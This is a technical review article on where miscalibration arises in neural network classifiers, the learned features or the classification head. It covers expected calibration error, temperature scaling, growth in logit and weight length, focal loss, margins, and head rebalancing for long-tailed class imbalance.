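# Where miscalibration arises in a neural network: the learned features or the classification head

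## Calibration, features and the classification head

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes and outputs a probability for every class. People who act on the answer often need the probability too. For example, a hospital might pass a scan to a doctor whenever the top probability falls below some threshold. This rule works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Many networks are poorly calibrated and may assign 95% probability to answers that are right only 85% of the time.

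A classifier turns its input into a vector of numbers, called features, and its classification head turns those features into class probabilities. Researchers have blamed each of these two parts for miscalibration. The head is usually small, so if the fault lies there, an engineer can retrain or adjust it in an already trained network with little computation. If the fault lies in the features, the whole training run may have to change.

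### The two parts of a classifier

Write x for the input and K for the number of classes. The feature extractor f comprises all layers up to the one that feeds the final classifier. It maps x to a vector z = f(x), the features. The classification head multiplies z by a matrix of weights W and produces K class scores, the logits: Wz, usually with a constant added for each class. Each class has its own row in W, and its logit is large when the feature vector is long and points in the same direction as that row. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to one:

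p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / (exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so scaling up the logits raises it without changing the prediction. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.98.

Ordinary joint training adjusts f and W together to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct class) over the training examples. This procedure doesn't define where f ends and the head begins, and researchers divide the network differently. Many count only the last layer as the head. *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (Jordahn and Olmos, 2024) counts all the fully connected layers at the end of the network, and uses three of them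 when retraining the head. Papers can therefore differ on whether a fault in the second-to-last layer belongs to the head or the features.

Most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from 10 and 100 classes, respectively. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from Google Street View. Tiny-ImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1.3 million training photographs. Most of the networks are ResNets, Wide ResNets or vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet stacks many convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers past that block. ResNet-110, for example, has 110 layers. A Wide ResNet has more filters in each layer and usually fewer layers. A ViT cuts the image into patches and processes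 them with a transformer, an architecture first developed for language.

### Measuring calibration

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy. A stricter definition of calibration applies the same condition to all K class probabilities, not just the top one, but most experiments on heads and features use the weaker definition.

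The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty of them have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 51 of these are right, for an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70, and 26 are right, for an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

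The ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 30 of the 40 less confident predictions were right instead of 26. The lower bin would then be underconfident by 0.05, but the ECE would still be 8%. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the mean confidence would be 0.85, the accuracy 0.81 and the ECE 4%, because the two errors partly cancel. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on one question set differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. That model is a difficult case to bin, because its stated confidences cluster on a few values such as 95 and 100, but the literature on image classifiers has no common standard either. Jordahn and Olmos use 10 bins, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues,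 2021) uses 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

ECE also doesn't measure sharpness, meaning how well the confidence separates predictions that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, showed this with a deliberately trivial method. They measured a popular pretrained ViT's accuracy on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images, then used that number as the confidence for every prediction. ECE on the remaining images fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. By accuracy and ECE, the two figures that papers most often report, this beat every serious method in the comparison. But the confidence no longer helped separate likely correct predictions from likely errors, and the cross-entropy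 loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45.

Cross-entropy catches the constant-confidence trick because it measures both calibration error and refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines the two in a way that helps locate faults. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible remapping of the output probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the loss that remains, and it is low when the outputs carry a lot of information about the true class. The trick brings calibration error close to zero but raises refinement error.

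### Temperature scaling, and ECE before and after it

The standard repair is temperature scaling, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which divides all logits by a single positive number T before the softmax. One trains the network as usual, freezes it, and picks the T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 does the opposite. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

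Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, and the softmax preserves that order. Each input therefore keeps the same predicted class, and accuracy does not change.

A network's expected calibration error (ECE) can be measured before temperature scaling (raw ECE) and after it (calibrated ECE), and networks can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured a raw ECE on ImageNet of 9.4% for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and 3.8% for a ViT. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the ViT. Most of ConvNeXt's error was a uniform bias in confidence, which a single temperature parameter could correct.

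Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, call one network more calibratable than another if it has the lower calibration error after both are recalibrated in the same way. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Stronger weight decay lowered the raw ECE up to a point, while the calibrated ECE kept getting worse. Someone who looked only at raw ECE would have credited weight decay with an improvement that temperature scaling could have achieved anyway, and would have missed that the networks were becoming less calibratable. Conclusions about where miscalibration arises therefore depend heavily on which of the two figures an experiment reports.

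### The finding that started the search

Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper covered both temperature scaling and the discovery of the miscalibration it corrects. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53% against LeNet's 4.85%. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%.

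They then varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew with depth and width, and it was higher with batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network during training, and with less weight decay. They reasoned that a large network soon classifies almost all its training examples correctly, after which the optimizer can lower the loss further only by raising confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, test cross-entropy got worse late in training while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Consistent with this account, Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas (2022) later found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that networks are typically well calibrated on their own training data, so the calibration error appears as a gap between training and test examples.

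Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality", and their experiments could not have shown whether the fault lay in the features or the head. This is because depth and width, though mostly properties of the feature extractor, also change the features that the head receives, and weight decay usually acts on both parts. The simplicity of the fix did point towards the head. On the image datasets, adjusting each class separately or mixing the logits with a full matrix worked no better than a single temperature T. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", more a matter of scale than of content.

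Later work has qualified both findings. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the newest image models of the time, including ViT, were both accurate and well calibrated. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues reported that three current networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident rather than overconfident on images like those they were trained on. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments for *CalArena* (2026). They call temperature scaling arguably still the most widely used method when there are many classes, but a version of the full-matrix repair with carefully chosen penalties did best on average. On images, it improved calibration by a wide margin over the uncorrected networks. Matrix repairs therefore did poorly in 2017 at least partly because they overfitted, and the error is less one-dimensional than it looked.

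### Three claims about the head

"The head causes miscalibration" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always say which they intend.

- **The repair claim:** changing the head alone is enough to fix the confidence.
- **The origin claim:** the pressure that training puts on the head creates the error.
- **The information claim:** the features still hold what a good head would need to produce good confidence.

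The evidence for the repair claim is strong, at least for test data that resemble the training data. Temperature scaling is a change to the head. Berta and colleagues write that, for a neural network, it "comes down to rescaling the last layer". Dividing the logits by T gives the same result as dividing W, and any constants, by T.

The success of temperature scaling doesn't show that miscalibration originates in the head. If the head has weights W and no bias terms, then (W/T)z = W(z/T) for any feature vector z, so dividing the features by T gives the same probabilities as dividing the weights by T. The repair therefore shows that the product of W and z is too large, but not which of the two grew too much.

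Changing the features can also reduce miscalibration. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2024) left the head unchanged and capped each feature value at a threshold chosen, like the temperature T, on held-out data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, clipping cut ECE from 17.52% to 3.98%, while temperature scaling cut it to 5.72%. Clipping gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in nine of the ten pairings of network and dataset. Anyone who infers from temperature scaling that the head causes miscalibration should, by the same reasoning, infer from clipping that the features cause it.

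Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads in a language model that earlier work had identified as responsible for truthful answers. (Attention heads are internal components of a transformer, unrelated to the classification head.) The best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all of it for truthfulness, but the best edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked as well. Although the study was about truthfulness, the same reasoning applies to calibration. If changing one part of a network fixes miscalibration, that is only weak evidence that the miscalibration arises there until someone has tried equally good fixes elsewhere.

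To support the claim that miscalibration originates in the head, an experiment has to change how the head trains and see whether the error appears. Jordahn and Olmos retrained heads on frozen features and argue for a version of this claim, that training the features and the head jointly can itself produce miscalibration. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) keep joint training but give the final layer a slower learning rate than the rest. With ResNet-101 networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this change gave calibration comparable to that of methods that add a separate recalibration step. Because it acts during training, it provides evidence about the origin of the error that temperature scaling, which is applied after training, does not. But the features learn alongside the slower head and also change, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement lies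 in the features, the head or both.

The information claim needs another test. Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena* that remapping the final probabilities can never lower refinement error, so temperature scaling cannot recover information that the logits have lost. A new head on the same features might recover some of it, because z often has many more dimensions than there are classes and W discards the rest. If even the best new head gives poor confidence, the features are at fault. The test has to include a measure such as cross-entropy, because the constant-confidence trick achieves a low calibrated ECE without any information about individual inputs.

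The origin claim can also be true while the information claim is false. Wang and Zhang suspect that over-training the top layers leads the network to compress its features too far, so that the features lose information needed for good confidence estimates. If so, the head helps cause the error, but retraining it afterwards would not fix it.

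## How logit size turns into overconfidence

Temperature scaling repairs much of a typical network's overconfidence by shrinking its logits, so one way to look for the cause is to ask how the logits became too large. Write w_k for the row of W that belongs to class k, ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, and θ_k for the angle between w_k and the features z. Leaving aside any added constant, the logit of class k is

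ℓ_k = w_k · z = ‖w_k‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ_k

The head sets the length of w_k, the feature extractor sets the length of z, and the angle between them depends on both. Scaling up z, or every row of W, by some factor scales up all the logits by the same factor, which raises the confidence without changing any angle.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, for a top softmax confidence of 0.936. Doubling either the length of every row of W or the length of z gives logits of 8, 2 and 0 and raises the confidence to 0.997. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the original logits to 2, 0.5 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 0.736. If the network is right on about 74% of inputs with similar original logits, then T = 2 corrects the confidence, which was 20 percentage points too high.

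Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) show how much logit size affects calibration in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 with a squared loss that draws the correct class's logit towards a target M and the other 99 logits towards 0. A perfect fit would give a confidence of e^M / (e^M + 99), which is 2.7% for M = 1 and 99.6% for M = 10. With M = 1, the trained network was extremely underconfident, with confidence below 10% on every test image. With M = 10, its ECE was 12.7%, lower than the 17.9% of a network trained with cross-entropy.

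### Why cross-entropy keeps raising the logits

For one training example, let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k. If the top class in the example above is correct, the three derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so a gradient descent step raises the correct logit and lowers the other two. The derivatives shrink as the confidence approaches 1 but never reach zero, because the softmax never outputs exactly 1.

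The same formula gives the effect of scaling all the logits together. If s is the common factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is

Σ (p_k − y_k) ℓ_k = (average logit, weighted by p) − (logit of the correct class)

When the correct class has the largest logit, the weighted average is smaller than that logit. The derivative is then negative, so scaling up the logits lowers the loss. In the example, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every one of them, so no finite scale minimizes the training loss.

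Held-out data differ because the network misclassifies some of the examples. If the correct class had been the one with logit 1, the loss would have been 3.07, and doubling the logits would have raised it to 6.00. A few such errors are enough to make the best scale finite, and temperature scaling finds that scale.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 150. The average cross-entropy on test images then rose markedly, and test ECE began to rise at the same point. Misclassified images accounted for the whole increase in cross-entropy, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in its predictions whether they were right or wrong.

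### What theory predicts for a head trained alone

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the growth proceeds in logistic regression, a linear classifier on inputs that do not change. A classification head trained on frozen features is a classifier of this kind. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly. For two classes, they proved that the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

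w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, whose direction puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of w(t) therefore grows without limit, roughly as log t, while its direction converges to that of ŵ. Going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles the length. The error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log t, although the training loss falls as 1/t.

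Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy with many classes. Their theorem requires small step sizes, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the log t growth to large constant ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes late training in this setting as mostly growth in length, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

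If ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows as log t too. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |

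They wrote that the rising validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse" and advised practitioners to use the validation error to decide when to stop training. That advice is sound for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but the rising loss is a warning to anyone who needs the probability.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a link between growing weights and miscalibration. In their model, the features are Gaussian, and each label's probability is a logistic function of the features with true weights w*. The labels are noisy, so even the best classifier should often be unsure. But when the features have at least as many effective dimensions as there are training examples, some weight vector still separates the training data perfectly. Wu and colleagues defined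 calibration error as the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities. They showed that if the weights grow without limit while their direction converges, this error stays above a positive constant and the test loss goes to infinity.

Their bound holds for any limiting direction, including the direction of w*, because a very long weight vector pushes every predicted probability towards 0 or 1, while the true probabilities lie in between. A classifier that has learned exactly the right direction can therefore be badly calibrated just because its weight vector is too long.

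Stopping gradient descent at the right moment avoids the problem, and the calibration error then goes to zero as the training set grows. But that moment is hard to find because it depends on the unknown w*. With real networks, Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the epoch with the lowest validation ECE improved test ECE but led to a significantly higher test error.

Late training can also harm the direction of the weights. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues proved that any classifier that fits all the training examples needs exponentially many of them to come close to the best possible accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Changing the temperature can't repair this damage, because accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the weights.

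These theorems support the claim that miscalibration arises in the head, but only in an idealized case. The features in Wu and colleagues' model contain enough information for a head to give exact probabilities, yet the head still becomes miscalibrated. In a deep network, however, the feature extractor learns to make the training examples separable, which helps create the conditions that make the head's weights grow. Soudry and colleagues could apply their theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as when the features stop changing or when just one layer trains. When the layers train together, z can grow as well as W.

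### Why excess scale belongs to neither part

Dividing the head W by T has the same effect as dividing the features z by T. Multiplying W by any positive number a and dividing z by a leaves the logits unchanged.

We can often make this exchange exactly in a trained network. Suppose the extractor ends in an ordinary layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Dividing that layer's weights and constants by a divides z by a, and multiplying W by a then restores every logit. So a head of length 20 with features of length 5 can give the same probabilities on every input as a head of length 10 with features of length 10. It makes no sense to attribute the excess to the head in one network and to the features in the other. Training gives no reason to prefer either part, since lengthening W by 1% changes the loss exactly as much as lengthening z by 1%.

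The symmetry covers only the scale that all the logits share, so faults in their relative sizes can still be located in the head or the extractor. A head can favour one class by having a longer row for it than for the others, and no choice of a removes that difference. Similarly, an extractor can produce a shorter z for a blurred image than for a clear one, which lowers the confidence on the blurred image relative to the clear one.

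Weight decay breaks the symmetry, because it penalizes the squared length of the weights. Let V be the weights of the extractor's last layer. Changing a leaves the outputs alone but changes the penalty, which is proportional to

a²‖W‖² + ‖V‖²/a²

The penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it equals 2‖W‖‖V‖. Weight decay on both layers therefore selects one way of splitting the scale between them. It also penalizes the product of the two lengths, which stops the logits from growing forever. Weight decay on the head alone doesn't guarantee this, because W can shrink while the features z grow to compensate, leaving the probabilities unchanged. An experimenter who penalizes only the head also needs to measure the features.

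Early stopping similarly limits the length of the weight vector. For convex problems such as logistic regression, Wu and colleagues compared the weights after t steps of gradient descent with the solution under a matching squared-length penalty. The ratio of the two vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. The match is loose, but it helps explain why early stopping and the penalty can both restrain overconfidence. Limiting length doesn't guarantee good features, though, and in Wang and Zhang's experiments stronger weight decay made networks less calibratable.

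Feature normalization removes the symmetry altogether. It divides z by its own length, and usually does the same to each row of W, so that the logits become

ℓ_k = s × cos θ_k

The lengths of W and z now have no effect on the output. The common scale is a single number s, which still has to be set correctly. Peng, Islam and Tu (2022), in *Angular Gap*, trained networks this way with s = 30. With ten classes, that value still gives a confidence of 0.999 when the cosine is 0.5 for the top class and 0.2 for each of the others. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, the ECE was 8.2% with normalization and 11.3% for ordinary softmax confidence. Fitting one further multiplier for all the cosines, which amounts to temperature scaling, lowered the 8.2% to 7.5%.

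### Measurements of head and feature length

Mukhoti and colleagues called the growth of the weights "weight magnification" and named the resulting increase in confidence as a key cause of miscalibration. To test the idea, they compared cross-entropy with focal loss, a loss first designed for object detection. If p is the probability of the correct class, focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where γ is a setting that the engineer chooses. The gradient of focal loss equals the cross-entropy gradient times a factor that depends on p and γ. For γ = 3, this factor is 1.13 at p = 0.2 but only 0.004 at p = 0.9, so an example has almost no further influence once the network classifies it correctly with high confidence.

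They tracked the length of the last layer's weights in ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the heads trained with focal loss were longer than the head trained with cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250 the order reversed completely, around the time the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated. Their ECE results for ResNet-50, with γ = 3 for focal loss, were:

| Dataset and loss | Raw ECE | Calibrated ECE | Fitted T |
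|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 4.35% | 1.35% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 1.48% | 1.42% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 17.52% | 3.42% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 5.13% | 1.97% | 1.1 |

On CIFAR-10, focal loss and temperature scaling reach about the same place, which suggests that focal loss mostly prevented excess scale. On CIFAR-100, the focal-loss network keeps an advantage after temperature scaling, so something besides the common scale must have improved. (Mukhoti and colleagues chose T to minimize held-out ECE instead of cross-entropy, which can give a lower calibrated ECE.)

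The timing fits the weight-magnification account, but the experiment doesn't show that the head causes the overconfidence. On a confident example, focal loss shrinks the head's gradient and, by the chain rule, shrinks every other layer's gradient by the same factor. It therefore constrains both the features and the head, and the norm of W alone can't show which of them mattered.

The squentropy loss of Hui and colleagues adds the average squared logit of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy. Because the penalty applies to logits and not weights, shortening W and lengthening z to compensate doesn't reduce it. In three experiments, the last layer's weights stayed much shorter than under cross-entropy throughout training, but the improvements in ECE were uneven. For a ResNet-18, ECE fell from 10.0% to 8.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.1% to 21.2% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs from ten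 classes. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it fell from 17.9% to 10.9%. Head length is therefore a poor measure of miscalibration, since a network with a much shorter head can be almost as badly calibrated.

Peng and colleagues measured the other factor, the average length of z, during training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it grew slowly but continuously under cross-entropy. This is consistent with the features contributing to the growth of the logits. But the features also grew, to smaller lengths, in the networks with normalized features, where the length of z cannot affect the output.

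Geometry is a more likely explanation for this growth than overfitting to the loss, the explanation Peng and colleagues gave. Changing the length of z leaves every cosine in the normalized logits unchanged, so the loss depends only on the direction of z. Its gradient is then at a right angle to z, and any step at a right angle makes z longer. Growth in z can therefore be a by-product of training that has nothing to do with confidence. To find how much the length of W, the length of z and the angles between them each contribute to larger logits, one would need to measure all three in the same training run.

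### Margins, curvature and the Muon optimizer

Confidence depends on differences between logits, which the margin summarizes. An example's margin m is the logit of its correct class minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong, and doubling all the logits doubles it. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) used margins in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* to connect calibration with curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change.

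Their central quantity is Q, the average of e^(−m) over the examples. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its accuracy is 1 in every confidence bin, so its training ECE is just the average of 1 − confidence. With K classes, that gap lies between e^(−m)/K and (K − 1)e^(−m) for each example. Averaging over the training set gives

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

They also proved that the curvature is at most a constant times Q if small weight changes can move the logits only by a limited amount. As the margins grow, training ECE must go to zero, and the curvature must too if that condition holds. Misclassified test examples have negative margins, and larger logits make those margins more negative. The same growth can therefore drive calibration error to zero on training data while increasing it on test data, which is the gap Carrell and colleagues observed.

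Morosini and colleagues also give an upper bound for test data, based on the smallest margin within a small distance of each image. This bound is too loose to be informative for the networks they tested. Each misclassified example adds at least 1 to the sum behind Q, so with ten classes and 80% accuracy the bound is at least 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, but ECE cannot exceed 1. They do not claim that their bounds are tight.

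The experiments tracked ECE and curvature as a small fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. On test data, the correlation between the two was 0.96 or higher for plain gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SAM, a method that seeks flat regions of the loss. It was 0.15 for the widely used optimizer AdamW and about −0.10 for Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions. Muon produced unusually large training margins, and its training ECE fell almost to zero while its test ECE stayed high.

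Curvature is unlikely to be the underlying cause of miscalibration, even where the two are strongly correlated. Morosini and colleagues note that rescaling the layers of a deep network can make its loss arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs, and therefore its calibration. Their explanation is that margins drive both curvature and calibration.

They then designed a loss, CalMO, to produce margins that survive small changes to the image. It adds two penalties to cross-entropy: one for predictions that change when an adversary slightly alters the image, and one for margins that change steeply with the image. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with four optimizers and measured raw test ECE:

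| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | CalMO |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| SAM | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Accuracy rose slightly in the Muon runs, from 80.3% to 81.7%. Muon gained most from CalMO but needed both penalties, since either one alone left its ECE above 4%. With ordinary cross-entropy, however, Muon's test ECE was lower than SGD's. Muon stands out for the contrast between its training and test calibration, not for an exceptionally high test ECE.

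Some of CalMO's benefit may come simply from smaller logits. Doubling all the logits doubles the steepness of the margin and quadruples the penalty on it, so the loss discourages large logits directly. Calibrated ECE would show how much of the gain temperature scaling could have achieved. The margin also combines the contributions of the head and the features. If j is the strongest incorrect class and y the correct one, then

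m = ‖z‖ × (‖w_y‖ cos θ_y − ‖w_j‖ cos θ_j)

Muon's large training margins could therefore come from longer features, longer rows in the head, or a better alignment between the two.

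## Unbalanced classes and unequal head weights

Differences in length between the rows of the head, which belong to the head alone, are easiest to see when the training set has many examples of some classes and few of others. Researchers call such a dataset long-tailed and measure it by its imbalance factor, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, for example, keeps 500 training images of the most common class and 5 of the rarest. (Many papers call the common classes "head classes", which has nothing to do with the classification head.)

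### Why common classes get longer rows

Suppose a feature vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the weight rows of two classes. The common class's row has length 2 and the rare class's row has length 1. Their logits are 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6 and 3 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the common class gets a probability of 0.86 even though the feature vector is equally aligned with both rows. When both cosines are positive, the rare class gets the higher probability only if its cosine is more than twice that of the common class.

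The difference in length comes from the gradient. For row w_k, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum of (p_k − y_k)z over the training examples. Gradient descent therefore pulls each row towards the features of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes. A common class has many more examples pulling its row. Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026) argue in *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* that a row's total gradient is roughly proportional to the size of its class, so the row's length and added constant tend to grow with class size.

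Temperature scaling can't undo this. In the example, T = 2 lowers the common class's probability to 0.71, and no finite T brings it down to 0.5.

But whether 0.86 is wrong depends on the test data. If the common class is six times as frequent there and the image favours neither class, the correct probability is 6/7, or 0.86. The usual benchmarks train on unbalanced data but test on equal numbers of each class, where the correct probability is 0.5. Part of the error on these benchmarks therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test proportions, not from a failure to learn the training distribution.

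### Rebalancing the head

In 2020, Kang and colleagues tested whether unbalanced data spoil the features or only the head. They first trained the whole network jointly, then froze the features and adjusted the head. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) credits them with pioneering this two-stage scheme. It gives their two main observations as follows: ordinary random sampling produced the best features, and adjusting the head afterwards improved accuracy significantly. They also found longer rows for common classes, and they proposed three adjustments:

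- Classifier retraining (cRT) trains a new head on the frozen features and samples every class equally often.
- Learnable weight scaling (LWS) keeps the direction of each row and learns one multiplier per class.
- τ-normalization involves no further training. It replaces each row w_k with w_k / ‖w_k‖^τ, where the engineer chooses τ.

Setting τ = 0 leaves the rows unchanged, and τ = 1 gives them all length 1. In the example above, τ = 0.5 changes the lengths from 2 and 1 to 1.41 and 1, which lowers the common class's probability from 0.86 to 0.68, and τ = 1 lowers it to 0.5.

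With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed part of ImageNet, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured an accuracy of 45.7% after joint training, 50.3% with cRT and 51.2% with LWS. The supplement to *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) splits accuracy by class size for Places-LT, which has 365 kinds of scene. The first row of the table is a network trained in one stage with focal loss:

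| Method | All classes | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 34.6% | 41.1% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
| cRT | 36.7% | 42.0% | 37.6% | 24.9% |
| LWS | 37.6% | 40.6% | 39.1% | 28.6% |
| τ-normalization | 37.9% | 37.8% | 40.7% | 31.8% |

The frozen features evidently held information about rare classes that the original head did not use. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) argues that τ-normalized rows are often far from the best rows for the learned features, which limits the gains. On Places-LT, though, τ-normalization did slightly better overall than the two methods that train the head, but worse on the most common classes.

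Another repair, post-hoc logit adjustment, corrects for class frequency directly. It subtracts τ log π_k from each logit, where π_k is the class's share of the training data and τ again sets the strength. With shares of 6/7 and 1/7 and τ = 1, the logits in the example become almost equal. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* notes that a τ other than 1 can compensate for probabilities that were already poorly calibrated. Balanced Softmax makes a similar correction during training. It multiplies each exp(ℓ_k) in the softmax by the size of class k and drops that factor at test time, so the head no longer has to learn the frequencies.

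A head can favor common classes even when its rows have equal length. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks with Balanced Softmax and a cosine classifier, then froze the features and retrained the head on class-balanced batches. Accuracy on rare classes rose by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT and 9.8 points on Places-LT. A cosine classifier ignores the length of the rows, so the improvement had to come from their directions.

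Some of that improvement may be overcorrection. The second stage samples classes equally but keeps the frequency factor in the loss, so it compensates for imbalance twice and pushes the head towards rare classes. Terven and colleagues report a trade-off between rare-class and overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

### Calibration after rebalancing

Better accuracy did not bring good calibration. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* gives these raw ECEs, with an imbalance factor of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets:

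| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full balanced dataset | 3.87% | 12.2% | 3.73% |
| Long-tailed, joint training | 20.1% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| Long-tailed, cRT | 14.9% | 29.5% | 8.97% |
| Long-tailed, LWS | 19.6% | 36.3% | 4.89% |

The long-tailed datasets are also much smaller, so imbalance alone doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. ImageNet-LT has 115,800 training images, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million, and a network overfits more easily with less data.

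LWS changes only the lengths of the rows, yet on the CIFAR datasets it barely lowered the ECE. Either unequal lengths caused little of the error there, or LWS evened out the lengths but left the logits too large overall. The second is plausible because LWS learns its multipliers by minimizing cross-entropy on the training images, which tends to produce large logits.

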